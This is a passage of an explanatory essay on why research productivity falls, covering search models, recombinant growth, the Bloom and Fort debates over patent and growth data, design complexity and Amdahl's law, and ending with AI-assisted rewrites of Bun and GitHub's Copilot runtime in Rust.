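Kortum used this rule to explain why the yearly number of domestic patents in the United States had hardly changed since the 1950s, while research employment had grown dramatically. If the total number of trials doubles every ten years, each type of product gets about 0.7 new records every decade, so it takes ever more researchers to produce the same flow of inventions.

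How much those inventions are worth depends on the range of possibilities, and in particular on its upper tail, meaning how quickly very good designs become rare. Consider three cases:

- In a *uniform* distribution, every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely and nothing scores higher. On average, *n* random scores divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, with the best score one gap below the top. The expected best is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1).
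- In an *exponential* distribution, the chance of exceeding a score *x* is *e*^(−*x*), so each extra unit is about 2.7 times as rare. The expected best grows like ln *n*.
- In a *power law* with exponent 2, the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², for scores of 1 or more. A score twice as high is only four times as rare. The expected best grows like the square root of *n*.

| Trials | Expected best, uniform | Expected best, exponential | Expected best, power law |
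|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.8 | 177 |

Each tenfold increase in trials adds about 2.3 units to the best result under the exponential tail and multiplies the best result by about 3.2 under the power law. Under the uniform distribution, it removes nine-tenths of the small remaining gap between the best result and the maximum.

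The expected gain from each additional trial falls in all three cases. Between the 100th trial and the 10,000th, it drops about ten-thousandfold for the uniform distribution, a hundredfold for the exponential and tenfold for the power law. Only the uniform distribution has a ceiling, so a research manager who sees each experiment yield less than the last has learned almost nothing about whether a ceiling exists.

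Counting breakthroughs can't reveal a ceiling either, because the *n*th idea has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record in every case. On average, a new record closes half the remaining gap to the top in the uniform case, adds one unit in the exponential case however high the old record was, and doubles the old record under the power law. Shrinking steps therefore suggest a ceiling, but they can also occur without one. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) works out the same calculation for other distributions, including the bell curve, which has no ceiling but thins out faster than the exponential. The best of a thousand draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million only about 4.9, a slowdown that would be hard to tell from a ceiling on a chart.

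The power law also connects the search model to Jones's earlier equation. If the best design grows with the square root of the number of trials, doubling it takes four times as many trials, which is what the equation gives when β is 2. No fixed β fits the exponential tail, where improving the best design from 5 units to 10 takes about 150 times as many trials and improving it from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many.

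To get Romer's result, with β at zero, the tail would have to be extremely heavy. Jones calculates that, on a scale where the worst design scores 2.7, one trial in ten would have to exceed 22,000 and one in twenty would have to exceed 480 million. Jones offers this to illustrate the method, not as a realistic picture of growth. So if research is a search through a fixed range of possibilities, some fall in productivity is very hard to avoid.

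Nobody has observed the tail of the distribution for technology in general. Kortum chose a power law because no other shape turns a steady flow of records into steady percentage growth, the pattern in the productivity figures. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it means the model's lack of a ceiling comes from an assumption, just as endless growth did in Romer's model.

### Three meanings of "low-hanging fruit"

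People who say that a field has picked its low-hanging fruit may mean that a finite pool of ideas is emptying, that researchers took the best ideas first, or that a lucky past result is hard to beat. These three causes produce different patterns over time. Suppose chemists have 1,000 compounds to test, ten of which work, and can test 100 a year.

If they test the compounds in no particular order and never repeat one, they find about one that works every year for ten years, and then none, because no compounds are left. Using up the pool therefore does not by itself cause a gradual decline in productivity.

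Now suppose the chemists can guess which compounds are promising, and their first 200 tests turn up six of the ten. They find three a year for two years, then one every two years for the remaining eight years. Their productivity has fallen sixfold, but only because they chose well at the start, so a steep early decline can be a sign of good judgement. They stay ahead of a team that tests blindly until the last compound, even though the blind team's record looks healthier.

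Records become harder to beat even if the supply of compounds is endless and nobody can guess which are good. If the chemists care only about the strongest compound so far, they can expect about five records in the first year but have a one-in-ten chance of even one in the tenth, although the compounds they test are as good on average in both years. Jones makes the same point with temperatures in Palo Alto. After many days of readings, a new day is unlikely to be the hottest yet, even if the climate has not changed.

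Records of a laboratory's failures would help to distinguish these three explanations. The typical new candidate should be getting worse if the chemists tried the best ideas first, but should be as good as ever if the record is merely hard to beat. Patents and journal articles provide little of this evidence because they mostly record successes. Real fields also combine all three explanations, since researchers can partly predict which ideas will work and most pools of ideas are large but finite.

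### Instruments that open a fresh pool

Astronomers without telescopes knew of five planets besides the Earth and found no others in more than two thousand years of watching the sky. In January 1610 Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter and found four moons within about a week. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier record would have forecast no discoveries.

The first discovery of a new planet, in 1781, is consistent with easy ideas running out. The pool of planets bright enough to notice with the naked eye was nearly empty, but the telescope opened another pool, which had its own easy finds and its own slowdown. Solar cells followed a similar course when tandem cells, which stack different materials, opened a pool of designs with a higher ceiling. A claim that ideas are running out should therefore be about a specific pool. Measurements can support the claim that single-material solar cells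 are nearly fished out, but it doesn't follow that solar power is.

Kortum's model leaves such events out because its range of possibilities never changes. Kortum suggested that research successes might also create general knowledge that shifts the range, but left the idea for later work. Jones replies that a single fixed range can cover every possible technology if some can be invented only after others. Nobody could have invented the smartphone, for example, before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. This view is consistent, but if it treats every surprise as having been in the range all along, no discovery could ever count against the claim that the possibilities are running out.

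New pools of ideas often come from combining old ones. The first telescopes combined two kinds of lens that spectacle makers already had. Weitzman (1998) models such combinations in *Recombinant Growth*, comparing research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed new ones. With *A* ideas there are *A*(*A* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. Suppose a laboratory with 100 ideas tests 50 pairs a year and one in ten succeeds. After a year, its five new ideas can each pair with the 100 old ones and with one another, which creates 510 new pairs, about ten times as many as the laboratory tested.

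In Weitzman's model, people never run out of ideas to combine. He argues that progress is limited by how many combinations they can turn into something usable. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) sets out the mechanism in equations. The chance that a pair of ideas succeeds depends on how much money researchers spend on it. Suppose each $100,000 spent on a pair adds one percentage point to its chance of success. A budget of $10 million spread over 1,000 pairs then buys one success on average, and so does the same budget spread over 10,000 pairs. Once pairs are plentiful, the cost of a useful idea settles at a constant, however many more there are. The model then has no fishing-out, provided that untried pairs remain as promising as the earlier ones.

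Most possible combinations of ingredients may be useless. When Paul Romer presented calculations of how many combinations exist at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones gives each combination a random quality, as in Kortum's search model, so most can be bad. If each of *N* ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^*N* recipes. When quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of the 1,024 recipes from 10 ingredients scores about 7.5 on average, and the best of the million or so from 20 ingredients about 14.4. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the best score, so steady percentage growth in ingredients produces steady percentage growth in the best quality, even without a power-law distribution.

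The weak point is Jones's assumption that researchers learn the quality of every new recipe as part of adding an ingredient. The twenty-first ingredient adds another million recipes, and if researchers had to test each one separately, progress would fall back to 2.3 units for every tenfold increase in work. Recombination also doesn't remove a ceiling. A trillion recipes drawn from the uniform distribution would still all score below 1, so a new combination gets past a limit only if it has a higher limit of its own, as the tandem cell does.

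Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured how common recombination is in anti-allergy drugs. Chemists can break a drug molecule down into functional groups, the standard clusters of atoms that govern its properties, and check whether it contains a group that no earlier drug used. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in new ways and 13% introduced a new group, a share that declined over time. In Teng's model of the industry, based on these data, if firms can't recombine, growth falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero.

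The counts are more reliable than the growth figures, which depend on the model. They cover patented molecules at every stage of development, including many that never reached a patient. They therefore show that chemists kept finding new combinations to patent, but not that the resulting medicines kept improving. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new functional group were cited more in later patents and came with a larger rise in the firm's share price.

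## Whether ideas are in fact getting harder to find

Fishing-out explains how research could become less productive, but only measurement can show whether it has. In the most influential attempt to measure this, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". Economists who have since studied firms' patents accept that growth per researcher has fallen, but doubt that a shortage of ideas is the reason.

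### Chips, crops and the whole economy

Counting the researchers behind a technology is difficult because many companies work on several at once. For chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, add up the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies. In the broader of their two measures, they count all of Intel's budget, because Intel concentrates on chips. For a conglomerate such as IBM or Toshiba, they multiply the budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. They then divide the total by the wage of college graduates to estimate the number of researchers.

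"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of researchers working to raise transistor density grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density grew a steady 35% a year. In Jones's equation, growth holds steady when research effort grows β times as fast as performance, so β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of performance. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is 6.7% a year, and 6.7 divided by 35 is about 0.2.

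A β of 0.2 is low for the most famous example of falling research productivity. It means that each doubling of density makes researchers only about 13% less productive, measured by the percentage growth in density each one produces. The total fall is large because density doubled about every two years. But researchers became more productive if we count the transistors they added. Growth of 35% a year for 43 years multiplies density about 400,000-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 20,000 times as many transistors to a given area as one in 1971.

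The result for the whole economy is much worse. Here improvement means growth in total factor productivity, and effort means national investment in intellectual property, again divided by the graduate wage. That investment includes software and films as well as laboratory research, but a direct count of American researchers gives a very similar trend. Since the 1930s effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues infer a β of 3.1, which means that each doubling of the economy's productivity makes researchers almost nine times less productive.

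"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares crop harvests per acre with public and private research spending. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Spending on research to improve seeds grew much faster, so measured research productivity fell. The size of the fall depends on whether research on protecting crops from pests is included.

| Measure of improvement | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
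|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |

These figures come from a check in the appendix and show smaller declines in productivity than the main results. The average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. If so, wages for graduates of the same ability have risen faster, and research budgets have hired fewer of them, than it appears from the statistics. Bloom and colleagues repeated every calculation with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. Productivity then fell about one percentage point a year more slowly in each case,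 but the overall pattern remained.

The crop figures are less secure. The two rows for corn show research productivity falling 35-fold and eightfold over 40 years, even though both use the same harvests. Nobody had direct data on how companies divided their crop-protection research among crops, so Bloom and colleagues averaged three related measures. Research that stops a new pest from reducing the harvest also counts as effort without any visible result, because the yield stays the same. Soybeans and wheat, like corn, show a fall on both measures, but cotton does not, so "everywhere we look" is slightly too strong.

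### What the calculation takes for granted

The method attributes any fall in measured research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, whatever the real cause. If farmers don't plant better seeds, for example, the calculation gives a higher β, as if better seeds had become harder to develop. Fort and colleagues object that the equation can fit any history if economists can choose a new β for each industry and period. With that much freedom, no data could contradict the theory, so a good fit is not evidence for it.

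The best defence of Bloom's conclusion is the size of the fall. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold decline in research productivity, and increased research effort accounts for the other factor of 23. A rival explanation therefore has to account for why 23 times as much research failed to speed up growth. Regulation or a financial crisis might explain a slowdown of a percentage point, but it would take something much larger to cancel a 23-fold increase in research.

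The choice of units also matters. Chipmakers can describe the same progress by the number of transistors in an area or by the width of each one. Halving the width quadruples the number, so width improves at only half the percentage rate. Because effort is the same, β doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. It is therefore risky to conclude that progress is inherently easier in chips than in corn because β is 0.2 for chips and 6.4 for corn. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, accepts that progress has become harder under Bloom's form of equation, but questions why that form should be the benchmark.

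### Counting ideas instead of growth

A more direct test is to count the ideas themselves. Klüppel and Knott found that American firms produce more new knowledge when more is already known, which is evidence against fishing-out in Jones's strict sense. They also found that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm rose over time, whereas it should fall if ideas were getting harder for every firm to find. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because the highest result tends to rise whenever more firms are compared.

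Klüppel and Knott found that firms' research productivity still declined from year to year after allowing for staff and the stock of knowledge, so growth in that stock did not explain the decline.

Fort and colleagues split the path from research to growth into two steps, asking whether firms get fewer ideas for their money and whether each idea contributes less to their sales. They matched patents to census records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 onwards. Research spending in these records roughly triples while growth in sales per worker stays fairly flat, which is the same puzzle Bloom described.

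Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s had found a fall, which inspired the theories of Jones and Kortum. Fort and colleagues also find a fall when they look only at listed companies. But those companies' share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55% over the period, as smaller firms and firms outside manufacturing patented more. A researcher who looks only at listed companies can mistake this shift for a decline in patents per dollar.

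They also estimated the elasticity of patents to research spending, which is the percentage rise in a firm's patents that goes with a 1% rise in its spending. This elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 by the 2010s. These are correlations, and a lucky discovery could raise both a firm's budget and its patents. But luck could explain the trend only if its influence had grown decade after decade.

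The rise in elasticity is not conclusive, because the baseline number of patents per firm fell in the same calculation once the economists allowed for spending. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of this test, but one of those two uses plain patent counts and research spending, as does the estimate that the elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48. A rising elasticity and a falling baseline can cancel out. Suppose a firm's patents equal the baseline multiplied by its spending raised to the power of the elasticity. For a firm that spends 100 units, the spending term rises from 3.3 to 9.1, so a fall of just under two-thirds in the baseline would leave the firm with as many patents as before. The rise in patents per dollar is therefore better evidence that firms' ideas have not become more expensive.

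### Whether patents measure ideas

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, many patents are worth little, and the patent office can change what it accepts. If firms now patent trivial inventions they once ignored, patents per dollar of research can rise even if invention stagnates.

To guard against this, Fort and colleagues used two measures of patent quality. One counts how often other firms' patents cite a patent in its first five years. The other identifies "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Per research dollar, both measures were higher at the end of the period than at the start. They also reason that if patents were losing substance, they would be less closely linked to a firm's growth, but the link grew stronger. Around 1980, a firm whose patents grew ten percentage points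 faster over five years had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In the mid-2010s, the difference was 3.7 points.

That last argument is incomplete, because a firm that gets better at using patents to keep rivals out will sell more without knowing more. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideas firms do not patent may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find.

The mix of patents has also changed. Manufacturers produced over 70% of the country's breakthrough patents in the 1970s but only 12% in the 2010s, when software, telecommunications and data processing firms had become the leading source. A rise in patents per dollar across the economy is therefore weak evidence about research productivity in any one field. Chemists might be finding less each year while programmers, in a newer field, more than make up the difference.

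Breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, dropped, and later began to recover. Fort and colleagues accept that this pattern agrees with Bloom's results for individual industries, in which research on a given technology yields less as the technology matures.

### Why more patents have not brought faster growth

If firms produce more patents and those patents still help them, growth should have risen with research spending. To find out why it did not, Fort and colleagues split the sales growth of patenting firms into the part associated with their own patents, the part associated with hiring, and everything else.

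| Five years from | Total sales growth | From firms' own patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | −5% | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987 | 27% | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The last three columns are in percentage points, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Firms' own patents are associated with one to four points of growth in every period, with no downward trend. "Everything else" falls from large gains in the 1980s and 1990s to small losses, though the 19 is partly an artefact because the figures first include finance in 1992. The decline has not been steady since 1977, because the earliest figure is the worst.

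One possible explanation for the missing growth is a fall in spillovers, the benefits that one firm gets from another's ideas. When Nike adds satellite tracking to its clothing, for example, it profits from technology that other companies developed. If firms have become better at keeping rivals from using their inventions, each firm still gains from its own patents, but the economy as a whole gains less from them. Fort and colleagues note that companies with more than 10,000 employees produced 59% of breakthroughs in the 1990s and about 70% by the 2010s, which might reflect such a change. They also cite earlier research that found that knowledge has spread more slowly between American firms since 1980.

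The table does not measure spillovers, though. "Everything else" covers whatever affected all firms at once, including the recession after 2007, changes in regulation and competition, and the move of production abroad, which matters because the data count only sales by American sites. Fort and colleagues present weaker spillovers as a possibility to investigate.

A defender of Bloom could also accept that spillovers have declined and argue that the ideas themselves are the cause. The transistor was useful to almost every industry, while a slightly better coating for one kind of valve is useful mainly to the firm that makes the valve. If research now produces more narrow inventions like the coating, other firms have less to borrow, even when nobody is stopping them. Economists cannot tell from patents and sales whether ideas have become narrower or firms guard them better. They would need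 to trace which firms use which inventions, and whether other firms tried to use them and failed.

### Crowding

Research can also become less productive because too many people work on the same thing. If a hundred teams each choose one of a hundred equally promising problems at random, they will cover about 63 of them, but they will cover at most ten if they all crowd into the ten most fashionable. Either way, they produce fewer results per team than if each took a different problem, and an outsider who counts only teams and results could mistakenly conclude that the field is exhausted.

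*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in 36 years of computer science, using 7.2 million papers and the careers of 3.7 million researchers. More than half of the researchers who changed topic moved into AI, and the shift was strongest in mid-career. Across 73,089 peer reviews, reviewers' confidence dropped by one point on a five-point scale.

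Lu and colleagues describe each breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, as raising the field's "carrying capacity" for ideas. In ecology, the term means the largest population a habitat can support, and it corresponds to the ceiling *K* in an S-curve. But new ideas were also depleted faster after each breakthrough than after the one before. They argue that a bigger success draws the attention of more of the field, which leaves fewer alternative approaches from which the next breakthrough could come. Today's dominant approach to AI was itself a minority programme for decades, after most of the field had discarded it.

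The study examines the ideas in papers, not how well AI systems perform. Its evidence also fits a simpler explanation, in which many researchers work through the ideas in a new area quickly and leave fewer to find. If researchers are neglecting good alternatives, funders can restore productivity by spreading researchers across them, but if the ideas have run out, the field needs a new source of them.

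Economists call the waste from duplicated work "stepping on toes". They model it by raising research effort to a power below 1, usually written λ (lambda). If λ is 0.5, then 18 times as many chip researchers do only about 4.2 times as much useful work (the square root of 18). Duplication would then account for a 4.2-fold fall in research productivity, and ideas getting harder to find would account for only the remaining 4.2-fold.

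The trend alone can't determine λ. When effort and performance both grow steadily, the equation requires only that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of performance. For chips, a λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 0.1 fit the history equally well. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods for this problem, lists such close correlation between inputs and outputs, poor data and wrongly specified models among the reasons estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

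### How both findings could be true

Fort's patent counts and Bloom's growth rates seem to conflict only if ideas and output grow in proportion, which Fort and colleagues identify as a strong assumption in Bloom's method. Suppose instead that every doubling of the stock of ideas raises the economy's productivity by 12%. Doubling productivity then takes six doublings of the stock, or 64 times as many ideas. Suppose also that β is 0.5 when measured by the number of ideas. By the time the stock has grown 64-fold, each researcher finds eight times as many new ideas a year but adds only an eighth as much to the percentage growth rate of productivity. An economist who looked only at productivity growth would calculate a β of 3, close to Bloom's figure for the American economy, even though each researcher was finding more ideas.

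The 12% is illustrative but plausible. Estimates by Fort and colleagues imply that a doubling of a firm's patents goes with a rise of between 9% and 29% in its sales per worker. The figure for the whole economy should be higher if firms also benefit from one another's ideas.

Almost nobody disputes that steady percentage growth now requires far more researchers than it used to, and there is good evidence that particular technologies yield less as they mature. The disagreement is over why the economy as a whole gets so little growth from so much research. Harder ideas, duplicated work, weaker spillovers and the modest value of each additional idea could all contribute, and a β of 3 does not separate their effects. A forecaster who treats that number as fixed will assume that research productivity must keep falling at the same rate, even if much of the past decline came from how people organised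 research and used its results.

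## Rising complexity

Complexity can slow a field that has plenty of good ideas left and is far from any physical limit. Progress takes more work as parts interact and people have more to learn, and it takes longer when one slow step, such as testing, holds up everything else.

### Parts that affect one another

A larger brake disc stops a car sooner, but it may not fit inside the wheel, and a larger wheel alters the steering and suspension. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this problem. A technology in the model consists of parts, each with its own cost, and engineers try to make the whole cheaper by repeating four steps:

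1. They pick a part at random.
2. They look up which other parts depend on it.
3. They redesign that part and everything that depends on it, which gives each of these parts a new cost, drawn at random.
4. They keep the redesign if the new costs add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise they discard it.

Links between parts make improvements rarer. Suppose a new version of a part is equally likely to have any cost between zero and some maximum, and each part's cost has already fallen to a tenth of that maximum. If a part has no links, one new version in ten lowers its cost. With one link, both parts get new costs, and their total falls one time in 50. With ten links, eleven parts get new costs, and their total falls only about one time in 14 million, because eleven random costs are very rarely low at once.

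Over many attempts, the cost of the whole technology is proportional to

attempts^(−1/(γ × *d*))

Here *d* is the number of parts that change together, including the one the engineers picked, so a part with no links has a *d* of 1. γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part on its own, and equals 1 in the example above.

| Links per part | *d* | Exponent, if γ is 1 | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after 1,000 times as many attempts, from 100 |
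|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 times as many | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 times as many | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.33 | 8 times as many | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | −0.09 | 2,048 times as many | 53 |

The first row shows ordinary fishing-out, in which engineers who test one part at a time find it steadily harder to beat their best result. Any further slowdown comes from the links between parts. The number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, though more parts delay the start of steady improvement. A machine with a thousand nearly independent parts can therefore improve faster than one with twenty tightly linked parts.

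In real designs, some parts have many more links than others. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, so its rate of improvement depends on the easiest of these routes. The part whose easiest route involves the most simultaneous changes eventually limits how fast the whole design improves, because the other parts become cheap first. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven parts. The total cost fell fairly smoothly when four parts tied for slowest, but when one part was slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. A forecaster looking at one of those flat stretches could easily mistake it for the limit of improvement.

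The model fits a well-known pattern in many industries, where costs fall by about 20% each time total production to date doubles. The formula gives this rate when γ × *d* is 3. But that value could describe either three parts that change together, each easy to improve, or a single part that is hard to improve. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is difficult to measure separately. They suggest mapping the links in real products and checking whether those with fewer links improved faster, but did not run that test. So their model explains how links could slow progress but does not establish how much they do.

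It also assumes that engineers try things at random, but a good engineer can rule out most bad designs in advance. Engineers can also change the links between parts. If they cut the links per part from ten to one, halving the cost would take four times as many attempts instead of 2,048 times as many.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Ben Jones calls the increasing amount people have to learn the "burden of knowledge". He found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing. CAI's *burden of knowledge demands new kind of innovator* (2015) explains that the burden also forces people to specialise, and Jones reported in a 2009 study that inventors had become less likely to move between fields.

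In another paper, Jones studied Nobel prize winners and great inventors. The average age at which they did their great work rose by six years over the twentieth century, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011). An older population of researchers could have caused the same rise, so Jones also estimated how productive people were at each age. Young innovators had become much less productive, and they did not make up for it after early middle age. Someone who would have done good work from 25 to 55 but loses the first six years loses a fifth of their productive career.

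*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* draws on a literature review by Matt Clancy, which found fairly strong evidence that researchers' ages, specialisation and team sizes have risen, though the evidence on age is more mixed in patent data. These trends could also have other causes. Teams may have grown because email made it easier to work with people elsewhere, and scientists may start later because they have to compete longer for a permanent job.

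The same essay treats the burden of knowledge as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, which would make it a kind of fishing-out. But the two have different remedies. Suppose the next advance in a field is as valuable as the last but requires knowing both chemistry and statistics, so it takes eight years of study instead of four. Someone who could learn both subjects in a week would find the new advance no harder to make than the last. With fishing-out, the remaining ideas are rarer or less valuable, and learning faster does not change that.

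### The slowest step

Faster learning and better design speed up only part of most projects. Suppose an engineering team spends 90 days designing a pump and 10 days running it to see whether it wears out. Better design tools can shorten the design work, but the wear test still takes 10 days.

| Speed-up in design | Design, days | Test, days | Total, days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
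| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, if a share *w* of the time goes on work that nobody can speed up, the whole process can run at most 1/*w* times as fast. When design takes 90 days, making it ten times faster saves 81 days. A second tenfold improvement saves about eight, and all later ones together save less than one. A firm that kept spending on design tools would see its research productivity collapse, even though the tools kept getting better.

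This ceiling applies only while the process stays the same. If design took almost no time, the team could compare thousands of pumps on a computer and build only the most promising, or test twenty versions at once. It would still wait ten days for results, but it would be testing a better pump. The ceiling tends to matter more for complex products, because more interacting parts create more combinations to check.

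### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave the best-known statement of the case that complexity slows progress. In 2011 he and Mark Greaves wrote an essay against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman AI would transform the world by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and that writing the software would take a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the understanding was unlikely to arrive by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes their explanation that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they "require more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it.

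The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it was a poor guide to AI because developers did not wait for a theory of the brain. Engineers can often find out whether something works without understanding why. Walsh, who agreed with Allen's general point, observed in 2016 that recent gains in speech recognition and computer vision had come largely from more data and larger neural networks.

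They can also design complexity away, which scientists studying nature cannot. A biologist has to take the brain's connections as they are, while a kettle maker needs to know only the voltage and the shape of the socket, not how the power station works. Dividing a product into modules with fixed connections between them keeps *d* small, and better tools can do much of the remaining checking. Computer chips are the best example, since the number of transistors on them has increased enormously without stopping the steady growth in density. However, a fixed connection rules out any improvement that would require changing it, so a kettle maker cannot decide to use a higher voltage.

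### Two large programs rewritten in 2026

Old software illustrates the complexity brake. Programmers often know what they would like to change in a large program but leave it alone because the change would affect too much else. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, had this problem. Its programmers used Zig, a language in which they had to write an instruction to release memory at each place that needed one. If they forgot, Bun gradually used up the computer's memory, and if they released the same memory twice, it could crash. Another language, Rust, handles most of this automatically. But Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements, and admits that the team would never have done it.

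Sumner, who created Bun, had AI do it in May 2026. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the AI system he used. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others saw only the finished changes and looked for reasons they were wrong.

GitHub similarly rewrote the software that runs its coding assistant, Copilot, in Rust. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents" (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports the cost and Toub's estimate of how long the rewrite would once have taken.

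| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

GitHub promoted its rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of AI agents. Toub spent about three weeks on the project. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. But nobody read all 800,000 lines.

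All three kinds of complexity problem appeared in Bun. The old program was effectively one block, and Sumner wanted to split the new one into about 100 packages so that it would build faster. Many pieces depended on each other in circles, and untangling them revealed about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided up and fixed. To deal with the burden of knowledge, other copies had first gone through every data field in the program, worked out how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answers for the rest to consult.

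The slowest step was making the program work. Claude wrote a first version of the translation in about two days, but none of it ran. Getting it to build and pass its tests took about eight more days, so the project would have taken about nine days even if the writing had been instantaneous. Checking continued after that, and when Sumner published his account in July, eight weeks after Claude finished, the new version was still available to the public only as a preview, although Anthropic was already using it in its own coding tool. Doing a year's work in 11 days is a 33-fold speed-up. Over the 66 days from the start of the work to Sumner's post, the speed-up is at most about sixfold, even if a version written by hand would have needed the same eight weeks of checking.

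The rewrite improved the software. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old Bun was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. The team had tried to fix these memory leaks in Zig but had not adopted the result, partly because it was hard to be confident that the memory was released correctly everywhere. In this case, complexity had delayed a good idea, and a better tool made both this change and future ones easier.

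### Why automatic tests matter

Both projects had the unusually clear goal of making the new program behave like the old one. Bun also had more than a million automatic checks, written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. A failed check used few resources, showed roughly where the fault was and damaged nothing that Claude couldn't restore. GitHub had automatic tests too. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub divided the work into 128 batches that people reviewed, while it kept releasing new versions.

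Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. Sumner counts 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a temporary setting in place, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit, which triggered a second mistake copied from the old program, where it had been almost impossible to trigger. Interactions like this make large systems hard to change.

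Engineer's Codex argues that AI agents are well suited to rewriting software because the old program serves as a specification, but that they miss that program's hidden behaviour. New products are harder because no automatic test can determine how an interface should feel or whether a feature should exist.

A good test also has to cover everything that matters. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had AI translate a coding tool from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, guided by the tool's scores on public benchmarks. Those scores can't show whether much of the extra code in the original was unnecessary or handled situations that the benchmarks leave out.

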